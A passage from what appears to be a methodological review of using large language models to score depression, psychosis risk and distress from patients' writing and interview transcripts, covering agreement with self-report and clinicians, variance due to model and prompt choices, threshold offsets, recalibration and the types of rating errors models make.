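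GPT-4's scores agreed more closely with the writers' own questionnaire scores when an essay explicitly mentioned the symptom. Over all nine symptoms, GPT-4 found explicit evidence about a quarter of the time, and the average correlation was 0.57 with such evidence and 0.39 without it. The difference was clearest for suicidal thoughts, where the correlation was 0.75 when the essay mentioned them and 0.21 when it didn't. GPT-4 found them mentioned in only 5.6% of the 955 essays, although 40% of the writers reported at least some on the questionnaire. A score for suicidal thoughts inferred without explicit evidence is therefore of little use, and a low one is weak evidence that the writer has none.

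GPT-4 also scored writers lower on average than they scored themselves, which the correlations don't show. Average totals calculated from the answer percentages that Ganesan and colleagues published are about 11.6 for the writers' own ratings, above the screening threshold of 10, and 6.6 for GPT-4's. GPT-4 almost never gave the top score of 3. For tiredness, 35% of writers gave themselves a 3, while GPT-4 gave a 3 to 0.4% of writers.

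The prompt may explain part of this, because it described a 3 as high severity, while the PHQ-9 asks how often a symptom occurs. A clinic that applied the usual threshold to these scores would miss many people who screen positive.

### Daily video diaries

Testing whether a model can detect a person getting better or worse requires repeated samples from that person, which essays collected once don't provide. *Large language models for depression assessment from brief daily diaries* comes closer to such a test. Its 108 adult participants, 45% of them in outpatient treatment, recorded a short video diary and filled in a questionnaire every day for 14 to 21 days. A language model rated depression from the transcripts.

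The most informative result is the within-person correlation, which compares each day with the person's own average. For example, if a man usually rates his depression as 2 and today rates it as 4, a model that tracks his changes should also score him above its average for him. This correlation excludes differences between people, which make most correlations look high. It was 0.45 (95% interval 0.40 to 0.49), so the model's scores and the self-reports shared about 20% of their day-to-day variation. The signal is real but too weak for a single day's score to show that a patient has got worse.

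When the researchers averaged each person's scores over all the days, the correlation with self-report rose to 0.61, since good and bad days cancel out. The averages also correlated at 0.53 with depression severity in a clinical interview at the start of the study, though the interval is wide (0.35 to 0.68). The diary and the interview were separate events, so criterion contamination isn't a concern. This 0.53 is close to the 0.57 that GPT-4 Turbo reached from life histories in the university study described earlier.

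The model's ratings were still related to the interview result after the researchers accounted for the daily self-reports (standardised coefficient 0.33, interval 0.07 to 0.58). The diaries may therefore contain something that clinicians notice but people don't report on a form. The study had 108 participants and the interval nearly reaches zero, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

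### Predicting later symptoms

Most people will be about as depressed in three weeks as they are today, so a text score that correlates with later symptoms may only reflect what a questionnaire given now would show. The score is useful for prediction if adding it to the questionnaire makes the prediction more accurate.

In *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, Hur, Heffner and colleagues at Yale (2024) studied two groups of 179 and 288 people, nearly all in the UK. They rewrote the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire as nine neutral open questions, such as "How have you been feeling about yourself in the past 2 weeks?" They replaced the item on thoughts of death with a question about what people found satisfying or dissatisfying in life. On average, participants wrote about 200 words in less than ten minutes. They also filled in the original PHQ-9 at the start and again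 three weeks later.

The researchers had 470 other people rate how positive and how negative each answer was, from 0 to 10, and gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) nearly the same instructions. The ratings measured emotional tone, not depression. ChatGPT's scores correlated with the human ones at 0.96 in both groups. The correlation between GPT-4 and the experts who rated depression in the essays was much lower, at 0.81, but judging how ill someone is is a harder task than judging whether an answer sounds positive.

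Tone correlated with the PHQ-9 three weeks later at about −0.6 in both groups, so people who wrote more negatively tended to be more depressed at the follow-up. The first PHQ-9 score correlated with the later one at 0.78 and 0.84 in the two groups. Human and ChatGPT tone ratings each still predicted later symptoms in both groups after controlling for the first PHQ-9 score, age, gender and education.

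By an estimate from the published effect sizes, the human tone ratings explained only about 2% more of the variation in later scores in the first group and 0.6% more in the second. Hur and colleagues also predicted each person's change from the data on everyone else. In the second group, the typical (root-mean-square) error of these predictions was 3.23 points, and the standard deviation of the changes was 3.25, so predicting the average change for everyone would have done almost as well. The predictions were better in the first group, with an error of 3.05 against a standard deviation of 3.39. Participants' average PHQ-9 score was about 6, so the study doesn't show whether tone would improve predictions more among patients.

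The word-counting program Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count added nothing in either group, although its scores correlated with the human ratings at more than 0.7. Tone ratings from people or a language model seem to contain something that counting emotional words misses.

Stallman and Haeffel (2025), in *A paper-and-pencil questionnaire outperforms GPT for measuring cognitive vulnerability to depression*, were less successful with a different kind of text. Cognitive vulnerability is a tendency to explain bad events by lasting causes that affect everything, which some theories treat as a risk factor for depression. In the Cognitive Style Questionnaire, people imagine 12 bad events, such as a low exam grade, and write down the likely cause of each. They then rate how lasting and wide-ranging that cause is, and what the event would mean for their future and their worth. The usual score uses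 only these ratings.

Stallman and Haeffel combined six earlier studies with 930 students and had GPT models, mainly GPT-4, score the written causes. They tested how well these scores predicted Beck Depression Inventory scores four weeks to six months later, after controlling for the first Beck score. They tried 30 prompts, adding more theory and data about the sample as they went.

Four prompts gave scores that significantly predicted later symptoms, though one or two would be expected to do so by chance in 30 attempts. When Stallman and Haeffel reran the four, two still predicted symptoms, and their scores correlated at 0.93 with those from the first run. For one of the prompts that failed, the correlation between runs was only 0.44. Repeatability helped identify a chance result here, but the two repeatable prompts did not predict symptoms in a second sample, whereas the questionnaire did.

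That second sample is weaker evidence than it appears. One prompt had a coefficient of 2.18 among the 930 students and 1.64 in the second sample, with an interval from −1.31 to 4.59. The estimate hardly fell, but the sample was apparently too small to show whether the effect was real. This prompt's result in the main sample is also flawed, because the researchers fine-tuned its GPT-3.5 model on the Beck scores of 75 of the students and then included those 75 in the test.

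The questionnaire's advantage is also modest. In the main sample, the first Beck score and the questionnaire together explained 37.7% of the variation in later scores. Replacing the questionnaire with the best GPT score raised this to 38.2%, and replacing it with a GPT score that predicted nothing lowered it to 37.0%. Adding either method to the first Beck score improves the prediction only slightly. The questionnaire, whose effect researchers had established in advance, seems to have done as well as the best of 30 prompts.

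Stallman and Haeffel suspect that the written causes don't contain the necessary information. Two students gave nearly the same answers, mostly that they hadn't worked hard enough or weren't outgoing enough, but scored 5.04 and 2.46 out of 7 on the questionnaire. One apparently saw these faults as permanent and the other as changeable, but their short answers about an imaginary exam didn't show this. The answers in the Yale study were longer and described people's real lives, which may be why their tone was slightly predictive.

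### The three criteria side by side

The table groups the main results by criterion. The last column gives the benchmark for each result, which often matters more than the result itself.

| Criterion | Study and text | Model's result | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician, same interview or text | Fodor and colleagues, trial interviews | Rank correlation 0.85 prompted, 0.87 fine-tuned | 0.96 between clinic rater and reviewer |
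| | Li, Zirikly and colleagues, clinical notes | Kappa 0.85 with the average of three psychiatrists | about 0.84 expected from a fourth |
| | Ganesan and colleagues, essays | Correlation 0.81 | 0.83 between two experts |
| Clinician, separate interview | Daily diaries | Correlation 0.53 | None |
| Self-report | Ganesan and colleagues, essays | Correlation 0.70 | 0.68 for experts |
| | Daily diaries, averaged | Correlation 0.61 | None |
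| Later symptoms | Hur and colleagues, open answers | 0.6% to 2% more variation explained (human ratings; ChatGPT's were similar) | First PHQ-9 correlates 0.78 to 0.84 with the later one |
| | Stallman and Haeffel, causes of imagined events | About 1% more at best | Questionnaire adds about the same |

Models come closest to human performance when they and a person rate the same document, but this comparison reveals the least about the patient because both ratings depend on what the document happens to contain. The diary result of 0.53 is lower, but there the comparison was with a clinician who had learned about the person in another way. For texts that patients write for their own reasons, agreement is likely to be nearer to 0.53 than to 0.85.

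The PHQ-9 takes about a minute to fill in and is more precise than any text score here, so a model's estimate of a PHQ-9 score is useful mainly for texts whose authors never filled one in, such as old therapy transcripts. Even then, estimates that correlate at 0.70 with self-report can have an average total five points too low, so they need checking against some real questionnaires from similar people before anyone applies a threshold.

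## How far the score depends on the model and the wording

Most of the validation studies above tested a few models with one prompt each. Another team rating the same interviews would probably pick a different model, word the instructions differently and ask for answers in another format, and so get different scores. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed in the 1960s, splits the variation in a set of scores into the part due to such choices and the part due to differences between the people being rated.

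### Splitting the variance

A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the model, the wording or the answer format. To separate the effects of these facets, a researcher has every model rate every person with every wording and format, then estimates how much of the total variance in the scores each facet accounts for.

If one model scores every patient three points higher than another, the gap counts as variance due to the model, and the patients' ranking stays the same. But if one model gives a lot of weight to poor sleep and the other to guilt, a man who can't sleep may score above a woman who blames herself for everything with the first model and below her with the second. This change in ranking comes from an interaction between person and model.

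Two coefficients follow, which correspond to the consistency and absolute-agreement versions of the ICC:

generalizability coefficient = person variance / (person variance + interactions that involve the person)

dependability coefficient = person variance / (person variance + all other variance)

As with the two ICCs, the first coefficient is enough for ranking people, but the second matters when a decision depends on the score itself, such as whether it reaches the PHQ-8 threshold of 10.

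Averaging over several conditions divides each error variance by the number of conditions in the average. In *Generalizability Theory*, a teaching module that dates from 1992, Brennan (2025) works through an invented writing test in which the person variance is 0.25. If each student answers three essay questions and the same two raters mark every answer, the error variance that affects the ranking is 0.09 and the total error variance is 0.12. The generalizability coefficient is then 0.25/0.34, or about 0.74, and the dependability coefficient is 0.25/0.37, or about 0.68.

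*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies the method to language models, using simulated scores for 120 written requests by learners of English. In the simulation, three models rated each request from 0 to 5 with four wordings of the same rubric, five times each. Repeated runs of one configuration had a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93, but the generalizability coefficient of a single rating was only 0.74. Alpha was higher because repeated runs use the same model and wording, so any effect these have on a particular text's score recurs in every run and counts as agreement.

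| Ratings of each text | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1 model, 1 run | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 wording, 1 model, 5 runs | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 wordings, 1 model, 1 run | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2 wordings, 2 models, 1 run | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 wordings, 3 models, 1 run | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Four ratings spread over two wordings and two models give a more generalizable score than five runs of one configuration. A team that always uses the same three models, and makes no claim about others, need not count the models' disagreements about particular texts as error, which raises the generalizability in the last row to 0.98. That figure applies only to scores from those three models. Kishore chose the variances for the simulation, so the table illustrates the method but doesn't show how much real models differ.

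### 880 raters for the same interviews

Lin measured this on real interviews, applying 880 raters to the 189 in DAIC-WOZ. Each rater combined one of 11 open models, one of five instructions, either the participant's words alone or the whole conversation, and one of eight ways of getting a score. The model either rated each symptom, using digits, letters or letters in reverse order, or gave a single total, and the score was either the most likely answer or the expected value. Lin made the analysis plan public before comparing any score with the participants' own PHQ-8 totals.

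The variance analysis used the 330 raters that added up expected values over the eight symptoms.

| Source | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Model | 30.0% |
| Model and answer format together | 15.8% |
| Person | 10.5% |
| Person and model together | 8.1% |
| Instruction | 7.7% |
| Answer format | 5.9% |
| Model and instruction together | 4.2% |
| Everything else | 17.8% |

The published variances correspond to a standard deviation of about 2.6 PHQ-8 points between models and only 1.6 between people. Even if every interaction that involves the person is counted as information about the person, the total is 31% of the variance, and the other 69% depends only on the rater.

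A score from a single configuration had a dependability of 0.11. Averaging over all 11 models, five instructions, three formats and both views of the conversation gave a dependability of 0.55 and a generalizability coefficient of 0.85. The average of 330 ratings therefore ranks people fairly reliably, but their absolute scores are still uncertain, because a different set of models and formats would have raised or lowered everyone's score.

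The exact shares of variance depend on which raters are in the grid, and this one includes some very small models and some odd formats. Lin recalculated the ratio of model variance to person variance, which was 2.8 in the main analysis, for more restricted sets of raters. The ratio was 2.4 with digit answers only, 3.0 with one neutral configuration per model, and between 1.9 and 6.3 when Lin left out each developer's models in turn. Model variance was larger than person variance in every case.

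Dependability may also not be the relevant measure for a single clinic. If a clinic always uses the same configuration, the model's offset is the same for all its patients and doesn't affect comparisons between them. The offset matters when the clinic applies a threshold or compares its scores with those of a clinic that uses another model.

### Offsets and thresholds

One participant had a PHQ-8 total of 5, well below the screening threshold of 10, but half of the 880 raters flagged this person as depressed. No participant got the same decision from all the raters.

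Bad raters explain only part of this disagreement. Among the 540 raters with an AUC of at least 0.70, which many published evaluations would accept, two drawn at random disagreed on the screening decision for 40% of people. For a smaller group of 44 that used only choices a careful researcher might make (the questionnaire's own instruction or a psychiatrist's, digits, expected values and sums), the figure was 31%. It fell to 12% for the 75 raters whose AUC, sensitivity and specificity were all at least 0.70, but picking those raters required knowing the participants' answers.

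Most of the disagreement came from some raters scoring consistently higher or lower than others. Lin compared Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B in their typical configurations and found that their AUCs were almost the same. The table shows how each model would classify 100 people like the participants, 30 of whom screen positive on the PHQ-8. The last two rows are calculated from the published figures.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
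|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| People flagged | 24 | 80 |
| Positive screens missed, out of 30 | 14 | 1 |
| Others flagged by mistake, out of 70 | 8 | 51 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 78 | 48 |

These two raters would look equivalent in a study that reported only the AUC, but in a clinic one would miss nearly half of the people it was meant to find, and the other would refer almost everyone.

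Across all 880 raters, the average offset accounted for 91% of the variation in how many people a rater flagged. In the middle of the range, raters flagged 13 more people in every 100 for each extra point of offset. Some of this relationship is expected, because the offset and the number of people above 10 are both calculated from the same scores. The relationship is still useful because an offset is easy to measure and correct.

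The offset also depends on choices other than the model. Depending on those choices, Qwen2.5 7B flagged between 17% and 98% of participants. Larger models ranked people better, but even Qwen2.5 14B, which had the best median AUC (0.85), flagged between 1% and 82%.

### Small changes with large effects

Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points, and by 85 for the most affected model, even though the symptoms and the interview were the same. These models probably tend to choose some letters whatever they stand for. Digits avoided much of the problem. For summed symptoms, the median AUC was 0.78 with digits, 0.71 with letters and 0.66 with reversed letters.

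The table shows how many people got a different decision when Lin changed one choice and kept the rest. In the last column, each version had to select as many people as had screened positive on the questionnaire.

| Choice changed | Different decisions at a threshold of 10 | Different people selected, equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 35% | 25% |
| One overall total instead of eight symptoms | 24% | 15% |
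| Reversed letters | 20% | 21% |
| Letters instead of digits | 13% | 15% |
| Whole conversation instead of participant's words | 11% | 17% |
| Answering as if the model were the participant | 8% | 11% |
| Rating as a psychiatrist would | 7% | 8% |

Asking for a psychiatrist's judgement made the least difference. Changing how the model was run made a much larger one. When Lin ran Qwen2.5 7B again as a compressed file in a different program, a median of 21% of decisions changed. Both the compression and the program changed, so their effects can't be separated. A research group that switches to a compressed version of a model should check its scores again.

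### Consistency without validity

Researchers who have no questionnaire scores often report internal consistency, which measures how closely a rater's item scores correlate with each other. The median in Lin's study was 0.91, which most textbooks would call excellent, but across raters internal consistency was almost uncorrelated with the AUC (0.02). If a model's eight item scores all reflect one overall impression of the person, they will be consistent whether or not that impression is right. Within a single model, more consistent configurations did tend to be better (a median correlation of 0.51), so internal consistency is somewhat useful for choosing among prompts, but not for choosing a model.

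Rewording the instruction was a better way to detect poor raters. Raters whose scores changed little across the five instructions tended to have higher AUCs (0.71), and so did raters whose scores would repeat well at a temperature of 1 (0.76). However, choosing each model's most stable configuration did no better than a plain default that used the questionnaire's own wording, digit answers, the participant's words and expected values.

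### Recalibrating with 40 questionnaires

Since offsets cause most of the disagreement, a clinic can try to remove them by having some of its own patients fill in the questionnaire. Lin drew 40 participants at random, kept the raters that reached an AUC of 0.70 among them, and moved each rater's threshold so that it flagged as many of the 40 as had screened positive. Lin then tested the raters on everyone else. Lin repeated the procedure 200 times and also tried other ways of using the same 40 people.

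| Rule | Two raters disagree | Correct decisions | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10, no correction | 40% | 61% | 83% | 67% |
| Match the share of positive screens | 20% | 75% | 56% | 84% |
| Subtract the average offset | 18% | 75% | 39% | 92% |
| Linear regression | 16% | 75% | 42% | 91% |
| Keep at least 80% of positive screens | 27% | 68% | 78% | 68% |

Matching the share of positive screens raised accuracy from 61% to 75% and halved the disagreement. That is a large gain from 40 questionnaires, but 75% is still modest, because about 30% of participants screened positive and a program that flagged nobody would be right about 70% of the time. The corrected raters also missed 44% of the positive screens. Linear regression produced the least disagreement, partly because raters that flag few people agree easily about the rest, but it missed 58%. A clinic that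 mainly wants to avoid missing people would do better with the rule in the last row, even though its accuracy and agreement are worse.

A correction may not work in a new setting. Lin took the offsets from the 189 interviews and subtracted them from scores for the 86 newer ones, which had automatic transcripts and a fully automated interviewer. The median share flagged fell from 51% to 23%, below the 34% who had screened positive, so the correction went too far. Thresholds carried over better, flagging 37%.

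The 40 questionnaires could also be used to estimate how common depression is in the group. Lin compared estimates from the questionnaires alone with estimates that combined them with model ratings of everyone in the group. The 95% intervals were nearly the same width, 25 and 27 percentage points, so the ratings added almost no precision.

When 30% of people screen positive, a model that flags the right number of people must be right about more than 79% of them all before its ratings narrow the interval. The combined method uses the 40 answers to estimate how often the model is wrong in each direction. The variance of a single yes-or-no answer is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. If the model is wrong about 25% of people, the variance of its errors is 0.25, so correcting the model is harder than estimating the share directly.

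### Agreeing on how many people, but not on which

Moving a threshold can't change the order of the scores. Suppose one rater gives Ana a 12 and Ben a 9, and another gives Ana a 14 and Ben a 16. If the second rater scores people five points too high on average, subtracting five still leaves Ben ahead, 11 to 9. The same is true of any correction that keeps higher scores higher, including a regression line that slopes upwards. If a clinic gives its one free appointment to the person with the higher score, Ana gets it under the first rater and Ben gets it under the second.

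The disagreement between two raters can be split exactly into these two parts:

disagreement = difference in the shares flagged + 2 × the smaller of the two one-sided disagreements

Two raters disagree about a person when only one of them flags that person. Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B flagged 24 and 80 people out of 100, so they had to disagree about at least 56. Raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 disagreed with each other about 40% of people on average. Differences in how many people they flagged made 38 percentage points of that disagreement unavoidable, leaving about two points. Lenient raters also flagged most of the people whom strict raters flagged.

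The two points overstate how well the raters agreed about individuals, since a rater that flags nearly everyone will rarely miss anyone another rater flags. Lin therefore had each rater select its 57 highest-scoring participants, the number who had screened positive. Two raters then differed on 18% of participants, so about 17 of the 57 people on one list were missing from the other. Random lists of that length would differ on 42%, so the raters shared a good deal of information. The remaining disagreement was mostly about people with mild or more serious symptoms, and rarely about those with totals of 4 or less.

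After recalibration, the raters' majority decision was right for 78% of people, slightly more than the 75% for a single rater. Setting aside people on whom fewer than 80% of raters agreed raised accuracy to 86%, but it removed 21 of the 45 people with a positive screen and only 22 of the 104 without one. The people set aside were disproportionately those who needed help, so the method saves work only if a clinician reviews them.

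### Whether the results hold for better models

The main patterns recurred when Lin applied the same procedure once to the 86 newer interviews. Raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 again disagreed on 40% of people, and the choice of model explained 26.2% of the variance, while the person explained 13.0%. But the same laboratory had collected both sets, and only 18 of the 86 participants were women. Lin also added the analyses of recalibration and equal-length lists after seeing the results from both sets.

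The larger limits concern the models and the criterion. Licence terms for the interviews kept all processing on a local computer, so the largest model had 21 billion weights. The models answered immediately, without writing any reasoning. The criterion was a self-report questionnaire, and no clinicians rated the transcripts, so nobody knows whether psychiatrists reading them would have disagreed less.

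Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, tested 11 open models under conditions closer to clinical use. The models, which had up to 80 billion weights and reasoned step by step, rated 15 symptoms from 0 to 6 using the first half hour of each of 678 interviews about early signs of psychosis. Their agreement on severity with trained researchers who had scored the same people ranged from an ICC of 0.18 to 0.77.

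Offsets again explain much of the range. Llama 3.2 3B separated people with and without a given symptom quite well (AUC 0.86), but its ICC for severity was 0.42. When Zhu and colleagues used its ratings to decide who was at risk, it flagged everyone who was at risk and 95% of those who weren't. Offsets remain a problem even with reasoning and a clinical criterion.

The choice of model seems to matter less among larger models. The two largest both identified 93% of the people at risk, and wrongly flagged 42% and 44% of the others. Their ICCs for severity were 0.74 and 0.77, somewhat below those of trained human raters. *Baseline Clinical Characterization of Participants in the Accelerating Medicines Partnership Schizophrenia Program*, which describes the programme that collected the interviews, reports ICCs above 0.8 between its trainees and expert ratings.

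The result was similar in the depression trials, where the three large models that Fodor and colleagues prompted had almost the same average error. With strong models, a detailed rubric and interviews that follow the scale, the choice of model may matter much less than it did in Lin's study. However, the three models could still have scored individual patients differently, and Fodor and colleagues tried only one prompt. On the clinical notes described earlier, GPT-4o did clearly better than Llama 4 Maverick.

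High agreement from one configuration may also depend on the interview. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores*, Chen, Horga and Escola (2026) had OpenAI's o3-mini score interviews from the same psychosis programme on the 24-symptom Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale. For semi-structured interviews, the ICC was 0.73, close to the 0.70 for human raters in an older study. The 0.73 is for the average of two raters and ignores constant differences between them. By the Spearman-Brown formula, it corresponds to about 0.57 for a single rating, and the ordinary correlation was 0.58. The older study didn't state which version of the ICC it used, so the two figures may not be comparable.

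For open conversations, the same model and prompt reached an ICC of only 0.42, and the model's totals averaged 28, compared with 38 for the clinicians. For the semi-structured interviews, the difference was about one point. A clinic that calibrates its rater on one kind of interview therefore can't assume the correction will work for another.

Clinicians also disagree with each other. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, 108 early-career clinicians watched three simulated psychiatric interviews and rated 100 possible symptoms. Pairs of clinicians gave different ratings 35.5% of the time. This figure and Lin's 40% measure different things, since Lin's concerns a single yes-or-no decision about each person, but the clinicians' disagreement makes it hard to treat perfect agreement as the standard. The best two of ten models matched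 an expert panel on 72% of items, outperforming 64% of the clinicians despite having only transcripts.

### When two models agree

Agreement between two models is easy to measure, and researchers sometimes report it in place of agreement with people. In *Establishing the behavioral feasibility of a structured story-generation paradigm* (Kurry, Delichte and colleagues, 2026), 60 students wrote a letter excusing a late paper, incorporating pictures of hieroglyphics, a spaceship and a maze. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each letter from 1 to 5 for originality, coherence and elaboration. The ICC between the two models' total scores was 0.67 (interval 0.51 to 0.79).

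Two people rated 30 of the stories, and the ICC between their scores and the models' was 0.50 (0.18 to 0.73), compared with 0.67 between the two models. The intervals overlap, so the gap could be chance. But the 0.50 comes from a version of the ICC that ignores consistent differences in how high raters score, while the 0.67 counts them as errors, which makes the models' agreement with people look better by comparison. The models may share preferences that the human raters don't have, perhaps because developers train them on similar text. Averaging the two models' scores, as Kurry and colleagues did, reduces only the errors the models don't share.

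The models also scored all the stories in one session, so earlier stories could have influenced later ratings. The combined creativity scores had no reliable relationship with a questionnaire about creative activities or a word test of creativity. Moderate agreement between two models therefore does not establish what their scores measure.

Kishore's simulation shows that the usual checks can miss a preference shared by all the models. The simulated models scored longer answers higher than human raters did, by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. The average over four wordings and three models still correlated at 0.88 with the human average and met every common benchmark for agreement. The generalizability coefficient was high partly because all the models rewarded the same long answers. Kishore detected the preference only by checking whether the gap between model and human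 scores grew with length. Lin found that talkative people were flagged more often than their questionnaires predicted, which suggests that real depression ratings need the same check.

### Irrelevant details in the patient's record

Irrelevant details about a patient can also change a score. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, invented 50 psychiatric patients, each with 15 relevant features such as diagnosis, sleep and depression severity. They asked four models to rate each patient's risk of needing to go to hospital, then added up to 50 irrelevant details, five at a time, such as eye colour, favourite season and whether the person liked chocolate. They worded the request in four ways and repeated each combination five times, for a total of 44,000 ratings.

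As details accumulated, the scores moved further from their starting point in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and wording, or in eight by the stricter standard that Panda and colleagues set because they were testing many hypotheses. The scores shifted in this way with every wording for GPT-4o mini, but with only one for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Prompts that asked for explicit causal reasoning with a numerical contribution from each feature tended to produce the largest shifts, and those that asked for a clinical expert's judgement the smallest.

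In their explanations, the models gave numerical weight to the added details. Having a driving licence raised one patient's risk by 0.5, and speaking two languages lowered another's by 0.5. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations may not reflect how the models arrived at the scores.

They report that the first five details caused the largest single shift, but this is at least partly an artefact. They measured the absolute distance between the average of five runs with the details and the average of five runs without them. Two such averages differ by about half of the run-to-run standard deviation even when nothing has changed, so some of the shift would appear without the details. Random variation of a constant size can't explain why the distance kept growing afterwards. A few of the "irrelevant" details, such as exercise and relationship status, may be relevant to a psychiatric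 patient's risk, so a model that used them wouldn't necessarily be wrong. Real records are also free text, in which such details are harder to separate from the symptoms.

A researcher can run a similar test on real transcripts by adding a few neutral sentences to each one and rating it again. Comparing the change in score with the difference between two runs of the unaltered transcript would avoid the artefact.

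### Conclusions about groups

A configuration's errors often don't cancel out over many people, so they can harm research on groups. In Lin's data, women reported slightly more depression than men, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sixteen percent of the raters reversed the direction of the difference, and 14% found a nominally significant difference.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, looked at the same problem in ratings of texts for qualities such as politeness, hate speech and emotion. At least one combination of model and prompt led to a wrong conclusion for 96.3% of the hypotheses, and at least one led to the right conclusion for 98.9%. Allowing only the best models reduced the first figure to 66.5%. A researcher who tries several prompts and reports the one that gives a significant result can therefore find support for a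 wrong conclusion, even without intending to.

Collecting more texts makes the usual confidence interval more likely to miss the true value. Messing (2026) explains in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that this interval reflects only which texts are in the sample, so it narrows as the sample grows, while the error due to the model and the wording stays the same size. Messing found this in a large collection of comparisons between chatbots, where intervals that took the model and wording into account kept their stated 95% coverage. Spreading the same number of ratings over several models and wordings also roughly halved the error of one benchmark's estimates.

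## Unsupported ratings, missed symptoms and other errors

An agreement coefficient measures how closely a model's scores match a clinician's, but not why they differ. Finding the reason requires reading the transcript alongside both scores. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) did this for 904 disagreements in *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews*, so their study is a good basis for classifying the errors.

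### 904 disagreements about cancer patients

Three psychiatrists who work with cancer patients interviewed 101 adults in South Korea, 88 of them women. During each interview, they used an app to score 39 items from 0 to 3, covering psychiatric symptoms, physical symptoms and how much these interfered with the patient's life. Another psychiatrist rescored 30 of the interviews, and the ICC between the two sets of scores was 0.91.

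GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now well behind the best models, then scored the transcripts using the same Korean prompt. The app had recorded when the psychiatrist entered each score, so the models received the matching excerpt along with the whole transcript. They didn't have to find the relevant passage, which made the task easier than usual. Their ICCs with the psychiatrists were 0.87, 0.84 and 0.82.

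Kim and colleagues counted a score of 2 or 3 as clinically significant. Out of 3,931 ratings, GPT-4o disagreed with the psychiatrist about clinical significance in 248, Claude in 301 and Gemini in 355. Most of these model scores were too high (57%, 70% and 63%, respectively), although the models were prompted to choose a lower score when the evidence was unclear. On average, the psychiatrists found 7.4 clinically significant items per patient, GPT-4o 7.7, Claude 8.6 and Gemini 8.3 (calculated from the published figures). The difference between GPT-4o and the psychiatrists could be chance.

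A psychiatrist who didn't know which model had produced which score reviewed every disagreement. In 303 cases, about a third, the transcript was too ambiguous to tell who was right. The table gives the causes of the other 601. In each cell, the first number is how many scores were too high and the second is how many were too low.

| Cause | What the model did | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
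| Scoring criteria | Misjudged frequency, duration or effect on daily life | 35 / 41 | 76 / 13 | 81 / 13 |
| Implicit cues | Read too much or too little into indirect remarks | 9 / 23 | 25 / 44 | 17 / 71 |
| Other information | Used evidence about a different symptom | 11 / 5 | 13 / 2 | 6 / 1 |
| Physical symptoms | Confused physical and psychiatric symptoms | 7 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 12 / 0 |
| Construct | Misunderstood what the item means | 1 / 7 | 1 / 7 | 1 / 8 |
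| Comprehension | Misunderstood the patient's literal words | 3 / 2 | 7 / 2 | 7 / 3 |
| Timing | Misjudged when the symptom occurred | 3 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 13 / 0 |
| Personality | Took a lasting trait for a symptom | 4 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 4 / 0 |

A second reviewer checked 150 cases and agreed closely on which were ambiguous (kappa 0.82), but that figure doesn't cover how the cases were sorted into the eight causes, which depends mainly on one person's judgement. The review also left out smaller disagreements, such as a 0 against a 1. GPT-4o's score differed from the psychiatrist's in about 16% of all ratings, and only 6% crossed the cutoff.

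### A symptom scored without evidence

A model can give a symptom a high score when nothing the patient said justifies it. It may treat general gloom as a sign of the symptom, misread a sentence, or use evidence of a different symptom, for example by scoring poor concentration from a remark about poor sleep. In Kim and colleagues' study, 98 of the scores that were too high came from misread cues, misunderstood words or evidence about another symptom.

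When a model guesses at symptoms the text doesn't mention, it is often right because symptoms of depression tend to occur together. The error is therefore hard to see in total scores, but easier to see in the model's explanation, where the supporting quotation is missing or about something else. Requiring a quotation for every score above 0 makes the problem visible. If the prompt tells the model to infer unmentioned symptoms, though, the model is following instructions when it guesses.

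### A stated symptom missed

A model can also overlook a symptom the patient described. Indirect speech was the main cause in the Korean interviews, where the models read too little into a remark 138 times and too much 51 times. For example, a patient might say, "My sister does the shopping now, I can't face people." This doesn't name a symptom, but a psychiatrist would probably infer social withdrawal. The psychiatrists could also see and hear the patients, which may explain some of the gap between them and the models.

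A missed symptom is harder to detect than an invented one because there is no quotation to check. One partial remedy is to have the model list every passage that might concern the symptom before it gives a score. A person can then review any item that scored 0 even though the model listed passages for it.

In *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write 2,075 questions of the kind that distressed people might ask a chatbot, and had Llama 3.3 answer them. Annotators found wrong or invented clinical content in 6.5% of the answers and a serious omission, such as leaving out crisis resources, in 13.2%. Because Llama 3.3 was answering questions rather than rating patients, these figures can't serve as error rates for scoring an interview.

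The difference between topics is still a useful warning. Of the answers to questions about crisis and suicidality, 4.3% contained wrong or invented content and 36.2% left out something important, so checking only for invented content would have missed most of the failures.

### Rules that the rubric doesn't contain

Misapplied scoring criteria caused 43% of the definite errors in the Korean study. Claude and Gemini mostly used too low a threshold for a clinically significant score, so raising it might correct many of their errors. GPT-4o's threshold was too low 35 times and too high 41 times, so no single adjustment would correct both kinds of error.

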